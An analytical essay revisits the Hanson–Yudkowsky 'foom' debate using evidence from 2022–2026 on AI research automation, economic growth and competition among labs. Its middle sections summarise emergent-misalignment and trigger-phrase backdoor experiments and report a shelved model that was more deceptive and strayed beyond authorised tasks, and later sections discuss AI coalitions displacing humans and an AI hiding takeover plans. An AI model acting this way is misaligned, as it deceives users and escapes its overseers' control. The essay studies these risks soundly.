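One could say that the laboratory as a whole is the self-improving system. A commenter on Hanson's post argued something like this in 2022, saying that companies improve themselves and already have machine intelligence among their parts. Another replied that companies show little sign of getting better at using what they have, since productivity differs widely and persistently even between firms that do the same standard work. The first commenter's description fits Anthropic well enough, but it would also have fitted Anthropic before any model could write code, so it isn't by itself a reason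 to expect foom. Machines now do more of the improving than they did then.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases research effort unless computing power for experiments is too scarce, and more effort produces more capable models. Davidson thought METR's findings greatly strengthened the case for the first stage but only slightly strengthened the case for the second. A doubling of speed without a computing bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic views of the second stage, but a shortage could still limit research later. Davidson therefore expected full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but thought a runaway explosion afterwards only moderately more likely.

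This repeats the 2008 dispute over dx/dt = kx^(1+a). The exponent a depends on every stage of the loop and determines whether growth would keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power. METR measured how fast one company progressed while computing power was also growing, so its estimate doesn't settle whether a is above zero.

The speed-up is also still far smaller than foom requires. To fit ten years of progress at the old rate into two weeks, a laboratory would have to work 260 times as fast, and METR estimates a speed-up of about two times at Anthropic. A strong enough feedback loop could close that gap, which is why Davidson's stages matter. "Basically zero" no longer describes AI's part in making AI, but it is still roughly right about systems that rewrite themselves unaided.

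### Hanson's test for real thinking

A month before "Foom Update", Hanson proposed his own test on Overcoming Bias. Google had just announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Hanson found its results on small language tasks impressive, but he thought it still basically "babbles" and could not think together with a person. He suggested instead having a system talk to itself indefinitely and keep updating from its monologue, so that it got better at other useful tasks, though he didn't know how to arrange this. He wrote that he would "sit up and take notice" when the main improvements to broadly capable language systems came from such monologues, or from thinking together on useful tasks. If the resulting abilities covered a wide range of topics, that would look to him like artificial general intelligence. He did not expect this for a long time.

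OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, less than two and a half years later. Engineers build such models using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They give a language model problems with checkable answers, such as in mathematics or programming, and let it write out long working before it answers. When the answer is right, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make similar working more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. This comes close to the arrangement Hanson was looking for, though the model usually learns from its monologues only during training, not while people are using it.

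Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, with OpenAI's later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of this large gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress on several measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, but warned that there may have been less improvement on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

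For at least a year or two, systems met the first half of Hanson's test. Pachocki would give the monologue less credit, since he thinks later training mostly harnesses an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 supports his view. The second half of the test, which requires a wide range of topics, is harder to assess while models remain weak at judgement. It is unclear whether Hanson counts this as a pass. He overestimated how long this progress would take, as did a commenter on "Foom Update" who saw a "complete lack of progress" on slow, deliberate thinking and gave that as the main reason for disagreeing with people who feared AI. Another reader wrongly warned Hanson that by the time anything met his test, "we are already dead".

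Passing the test makes AAGI seem closer, but it doesn't make one project more likely to dominate. It does weaken Hanson's reason for treating current systems as only weak evidence, which was that AAGI was too far away to resemble them.

### Could foom come from a different kind of AI?

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety through neuroscience, thinks language models are poor evidence about foom because they will never become superintelligent. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects the danger to come from an undiscovered learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex. The cortex has much the same structure throughout, and the genome that specifies the whole brain is fairly small. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to this design. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" and that language models lack it.

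He guesses that once such an algorithm does anything impressive, getting it to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of work. In the "AI 2027" scenario, the same step takes millions of person-years. He also guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train a human-level version from scratch. The algorithm might go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, or within one training run.

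Byrnes explains the difference with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). People who expect language models to take off think the effort will rise sharply as AI does more of the research, whereas Byrnes thinks the difficulty will fall sharply when somebody finds the right algorithm. He therefore expects a sharp and local takeoff even without self-improvement, and considers Yudkowsky's emphasis on AI doing AI research somewhat beside the point.

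Byrnes and Hanson both assume that today's AI systems need not resemble the ones that matter, but they draw opposite conclusions. If that assumption is right, neither the lack of self-improvement in 2022 nor the activity in AI laboratories in 2026 is strong evidence for either side. The debate then rests on the same questions as in 2008, about apes, brains and how lumpy progress is.

Byrnes's numbers are guesses, and one reader complained that little except his intuition supported the most controversial ones. Another observed that several alternatives to the transformer match it without beating it by much, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that these designs might all share the limits of one general approach. Byrnes also wrote that imitating human text gives language models a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. A reader objected that reinforcement learning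 could take them past it, since a computer can reward a correct proof even if nobody knew the solution beforehand. A commenter on "Foom Update" had suggested that AI already contained at least part of any core of intelligence. Further advances, the commenter thought, would come from additions to that core, much as humans advanced through culture and writing, and such additions have so far brought considerable progress.

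### Are a model's values separate from the rest of it?

Hanson's second observation was true of the training objective, which is simple and separate from the network. During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's score on that objective, then adjusts the parameters to improve the score. But the finished model doesn't use the objective when it acts. Whatever makes it agree to one request and refuse another is in the same parameters as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and nobody wrote it as a separate part.

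Later training mixes skills and values further. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Engineers who train a model for one of these can also change another.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. The examples contained no discussion of ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving people dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no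 such answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, about 6% of the further-trained model's answers were misaligned.

The comparison experiments are more informative than the rates. The same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as a bad programming habit. If its values had been "very separate" from its skills, narrow training in coding should not have changed them.

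People did this retraining, so it is not value drift in Hanson's sense, which comes from an AI modifying itself. But it makes such drift more plausible, because the values in the experiment changed after a much smaller modification than those foom involves. An AI that retrained itself to do one job better could also change how it behaves elsewhere, without anyone, including the AI, intending it.

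Drift may also matter less than mistakes in an AI's initial values, as one of Hanson's readers objected. Another reader proposed using the term "value drift" for values that work well in familiar situations but become deadly once the system is much more capable. That reader expected many warnings if people used the system widely while its abilities grew.

OpenAI got a warning of roughly this kind in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The unwanted conduct came from OpenAI's own training rather than from a system rewriting itself, so it is closer to a mistake in the initial values than to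 Hanson's drift. OpenAI noticed the problem before release, as Hanson would have expected, and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Tests can miss behavior that appears only under conditions the testers didn't try. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present, but otherwise seemed normal, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed it.

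## Will one AI project pull ahead, or will the whole economy speed up?

In "Foom Update", Hanson argued against a sudden AI takeover but barely described the future he expected instead. A month later, Hanson (2022) described it in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, treating AI as a broad category of technology, like energy or transport. In his scenario, many suppliers sell AI systems of similar ability at similar prices. The systems improve gradually, no faster than customers can put them to use, and each is about as specialised as a human worker. They slowly displace people from particular tasks, and people deal with most problems as they appear.

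Hanson still thought that most innovations are small. He added that progress in a narrow technology often comes in jumps, but that these average out across a wide category. If n equally important fields advance independently, their average is smoother than any one of them by a factor of √n, so a hundred fields together are ten times as smooth as one. Hanson considered "mental tasks" a wider category than energy or transport, so a breakthrough that transformed all mental tasks would have to be even bigger than one that transformed either of those. But the averaging works only if the fields are independent, and larger neural networks improved translation, programming and question answering at the same time.

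Hanson expected AIs to harm people mainly through roles that people already fill, such as employer, supplier or soldier. Competition limits this harm today, since workers can change employers and armies deter each other. If an AI that schedules a firm's taxis stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. But an AI running a whole firm or army could do substantial damage before its owners cut off its supplies. Hanson compared this to a coup by human managers or officers, which people already know how to handle. For cars and planes, which can hurt bystanders, he thought liability insurance was enough.

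Insurance is a reasonable way to handle the risks of a taxi or a plane, but it works poorly for an army, because after a successful coup there may be no court left to enforce a claim.

### Broad growth can still be very fast

On 3 March 2023, when ChatGPT had alarmed many people, Hanson wrote in *AI Risk, Again* that if past trends continue, the world economy will enter a transition some time in the next few centuries. It would last about ten years, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. He thought the most likely cause was AI, perhaps in the form of ems (computer emulations of human brains). He noted that a fully automated factory already has a doubling time of a few months, and that another speed-up might follow within a year or two.

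An economy that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. At today's rate, T = 15, it grows 4.7% a year. If it doubled every three months, it would become sixteen times as large in a year, and a century of growth at today's rate would take about twenty months.

Doubling every three months would still be much slower than foom, since the sixty doublings that Hanson associated with a week of foom would take fifteen years. The gains would also be spread over many firms and countries. Hanson conceded that the rise of humans, farming and industry may each have come from a single innovation, but in those cases large parts of the world grew together. To overtake everyone else, one small venture would have to keep its key innovation from them while it grew. Its system would also have to be a full agent with its own plans and be extremely good at internal coordination.

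In *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, one reader took this last point to mean that a superintelligence would have the coordination problems of a large firm, and found that odd. The reader's best guess was that training a neural network might count as solving a coordination problem among its nodes.

Fast growth also makes a short lead more valuable, which is a problem for Hanson's argument. In an economy growing at 4.7% a year, a firm six months behind the leader is about 2% smaller. If everything doubles every three months, the same delay leaves it at a quarter of the leader's size. Hanson's scenario therefore also needs rivals to copy each other much faster, which he didn't argue for in either post.

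He also thought a ten-year transition would give people plenty of time to detect misaligned systems through ordinary testing. A few days later he added that a model like ChatGPT could not foom even if it reached human performance, because it would also have to be very good at designing and testing new architectures. AI was much further from doing that work in 2023 than it is now.

### Can old trends limit a new mechanism?

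Shapira (2023), in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, asked what rule allowed Hanson to extrapolate from past economic transitions. To predict whether a single 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth, someone would work out the effects of the blast from physics. They would not be reassured that earlier economic changes took years rather than minutes. Shapira thought people can tell whether a trend is relevant only after working out the mechanism, and by then they hardly need the trend.

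Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira called his rates arbitrary but offered "no other basis for estimating such rates". He thought the disaster also required several other unlikely assumptions. Shapira answered that some simple AI designs, among all those possible, can plan how to reach almost any outcome, and asked why the path to the first such design should be long.

Shapira is right that a few past transitions cannot establish a maximum speed for a process that works differently. But the bomb example favors his argument, because physicists know what bombs do, while nobody can calculate how fast an AI would improve itself. Without such a calculation, the historical trend is some evidence, though much too weak to rule out a faster change.

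Commenters in the same thread also argued about whether anyone would notice a foom beginning. One pointed out that an AI becomes superintelligent only after it fooms, so superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. Another replied that companies had no good way of measuring dangerous abilities and nothing that would stop a training run when a model crossed a threshold. Even a company that did stop would be tempted to resume, since its rivals might be close behind. A further comment was that businesses track revenue closely and would soon see customers leaving. But an AI planning a takeover has no reason to annoy customers before it succeeds.

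### Could many AIs push humans aside together?

Daniel Kokotajlo made a different objection in 2022. He pointed out that plenty of people who expect smooth progress, including Christiano, still fear an AI coup. Kokotajlo thought that AIs built by competing companies could together displace humans without any one of them fooming. He compared them to the European powers, which fought each other constantly yet divided up much of the world more or less peacefully. He imagined a Native American prophet advising his people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the European balance of power, which would have been disastrous. AIs might cooperate even more easily, since many could be copies of the same model and have similar values.

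Hanson answered that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. Kokotajlo had compared humanity's position to that of horses. Hanson pointed out that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out in a society of horses, each serving a particular horse.

Kokotajlo replied with a story about Atlantis, an island that European explorers reach in 1500. Its people buy European goods and labour, but their religion forbids them to understand how European technology works. The islanders represent humans who can use what AIs invent but cannot keep up with the research. By 1800 Europeans outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy, though they arrived as traders, servants and slaves. Kokotajlo thought the islanders should expect to lose control, and perhaps their lives, long before then.

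Hanson gave a fuller answer in a recent interview, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*. He asked why 95% of a country doesn't kill the other 5%, such as the retired, and take their property. He answered that the survivors would then wonder whether they were next. In his view, AIs that share law, finance and government with humans would have the same reason to leave humans alone. He admitted that the danger would be greater if AIs lived apart under their own institutions. One of his defenders has made a related point about clever people, who might win a fight against everyone else but don't see themselves as a group with a common cause.

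Sharing institutions probably does help to keep the peace, but I don't think it disposes of Atlantis.

The fear of being the next victim is weaker when a clear line separates the victims from everyone else. Colonial powers respected each other's property while taking land from people on the other side of such a line, and copies of one model would have even less to fear from each other. Kokotajlo accepts nearly everything in Hanson's scenario, including the competition and the gradual growth, which makes his objection hard for Hanson to dismiss, but it is not an argument for foom.

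People could also use AI to concentrate power. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson warned that AI's economic gains could concentrate global power and undermine political institutions unless people strengthen those institutions' local foundations.

### How close are the leading models?

Hanson wrote in June 2022 that the best machine-learning systems seemed "relatively close to each other in their abilities". This was still true of public models in late 2026. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test whose environments are all solvable by humans, in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In November, Mowshowitz reported scores on the standard setup of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies had gained roughly 70 points or more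 in eight months, and they were about 9 points apart. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the ranking depends on how the test is run.

Google's Gemini 4 is also among the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. Chinese developers have stayed this close even though their largest sites have far less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. The small gap between Chinese models and the leaders fits Hanson's view that knowledge leaks quickly between competitors.

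But a lead of a few months matters more than it used to. METR's time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, so a developer six months behind has models that can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader's can.

Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. In October 2026 the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof, produced by an internal Anthropic model, that refutes two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are for computers. Outsiders can't measure how far such models are ahead of their rivals', so the true gap could be larger than the public one.

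Public models are close in capability, which supports Hanson's description of the industry so far. This is weaker evidence against a later foom, because Yudkowsky expected the leap to come only after a threshold. The few American companies in the lead are also a narrower group than the many competing suppliers Hanson described.

### AI in the American economy

Hanson put AI's contribution to the economy in 2022 at less than 5%, and thought it was a long way from being large. The American economy in 2026 shows no sign of the transition he forecast. Axios reported in November that output had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because of investment in AI. At that rate, an economy takes more than sixteen years to double. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over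 the past two years.

Building a data centre adds to output whether or not its AI makes anyone more productive. Output per hour is therefore a better guide than total output to AI's effect on the rest of the economy, though many other things also influence it. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson credited AI with a productivity boom in 2025, but Smith answered "We don't know" in *Roundup #78*.

The employment figures are just as hard to interpret. HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 and that payrolls had fallen by 6,000. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. They traced the gap to slower hiring and named AI as a possible cause. These figures rule out mass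 displacement so far, but they don't isolate AI's effect on hiring.

AI can also cause job losses indirectly. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht has spoken to people in markets such as the Philippines, where AI has allowed firms to lower their prices and put more pressure on American companies. American jobs lost this way would probably appear in the statistics as losses to foreign competition.

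Some experts think AI could already do far more work than it does. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35 staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. He called this a thought experiment, and many of his former colleagues disliked it. But Wiblin noted in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an August 2026 review of AI's rapid progress, that AI still struggled to run a business.

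A theory of "weak links" could explain why impressive AI has had so little effect on economic totals. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese version of his article, the economist Charles I. Jones compares the economy to a chain in which the tasks that people still do hold back the rest. In a simple version, every product needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. If machines take over a share s of the work at no cost and the workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Automating half the work only doubles output, and automating 90% raises it tenfold. Spread over thirty years, that tenfold rise would add about 8% a year to growth.

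Writing code, for example, is only one step in getting a program to its users. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

American income per head has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, though this may take decades. The forecasters in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected less, with a median forecast of 2.5% a year. If AI progressed rapidly, experts expected growth of about 4% and around 10 million jobs lost to AI by 2050. Anton Korinek, an economist who now works at Anthropic, is much closer to Hanson on speed. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports his warning that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion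 within three years.

Hanson was right that AI remained far from displacing most workers, at least for the four years after "Foom Update". His growth forecast is much more radical than most economists', and the 2026 figures don't test it yet.

### What Hanson thought in 2026

Hanson now worries more about culture than about AI. He told Info-Tech that he had come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the future he described in *The Age of Em* would arrive later than he had hoped, but he still saw a substantial chance that ems would be the first human-level AI.

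Hanson expects a delay because of his theory of cultural evolution. Three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear. Today the world has a few very large ones. Technology and business methods improve faster inside a large culture, but with so few cultures competing, bad shared values can persist and spread. Hanson expects today's civilisation to peak and decline, and others to replace it, before people reach the most advanced technologies. He gave a similar warning on The Trajectory, an interview series about posthuman intelligence. Most of his autumn 2026 posts were about cultural drift.

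This forecast conflicts sharply with predictions that AI will outdo the best human researchers in 2027. If those predictions are right, a slow cultural decline would come too late to delay that milestone.

In *This Time Is Always Different*, Hanson (2026) described AIs as humanity's descendants, made from human writing and inheriting human values from it, including some respect for ancestors. He accepted that they might kill their ancestors but did not expect it. In the Info-Tech interview, he called it a "pretty robust prediction" that more capable successors would eventually run the world, as farmers replaced foragers and industrial societies replaced farmers. He again rejected the idea that AIs would merge into a single agent. He suggested insurance against losing one's job to AI, and modest legal liability to deter the worst outcomes.

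A reader thought Hanson had changed his mind, because he used to say AI of this kind was decades or centuries away. Hanson replied that he had said nothing about timescales.

Hanson opposed a pause in AI development. He argued that regions that blocked big changes have usually done badly, and that a committee able to pause AI worldwide would be frighteningly powerful. He also argued that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. When readers asked for an example of a blocked technology, he named nuclear energy. One reader objected that the United States alone has 94 working reactors, and Hanson answered that the potential was "vastly larger". Another pointed out that his evidence comes from regions that blocked a change while others went ahead. In a global pause, no region would go ahead, so people couldn't see what they had lost by waiting.
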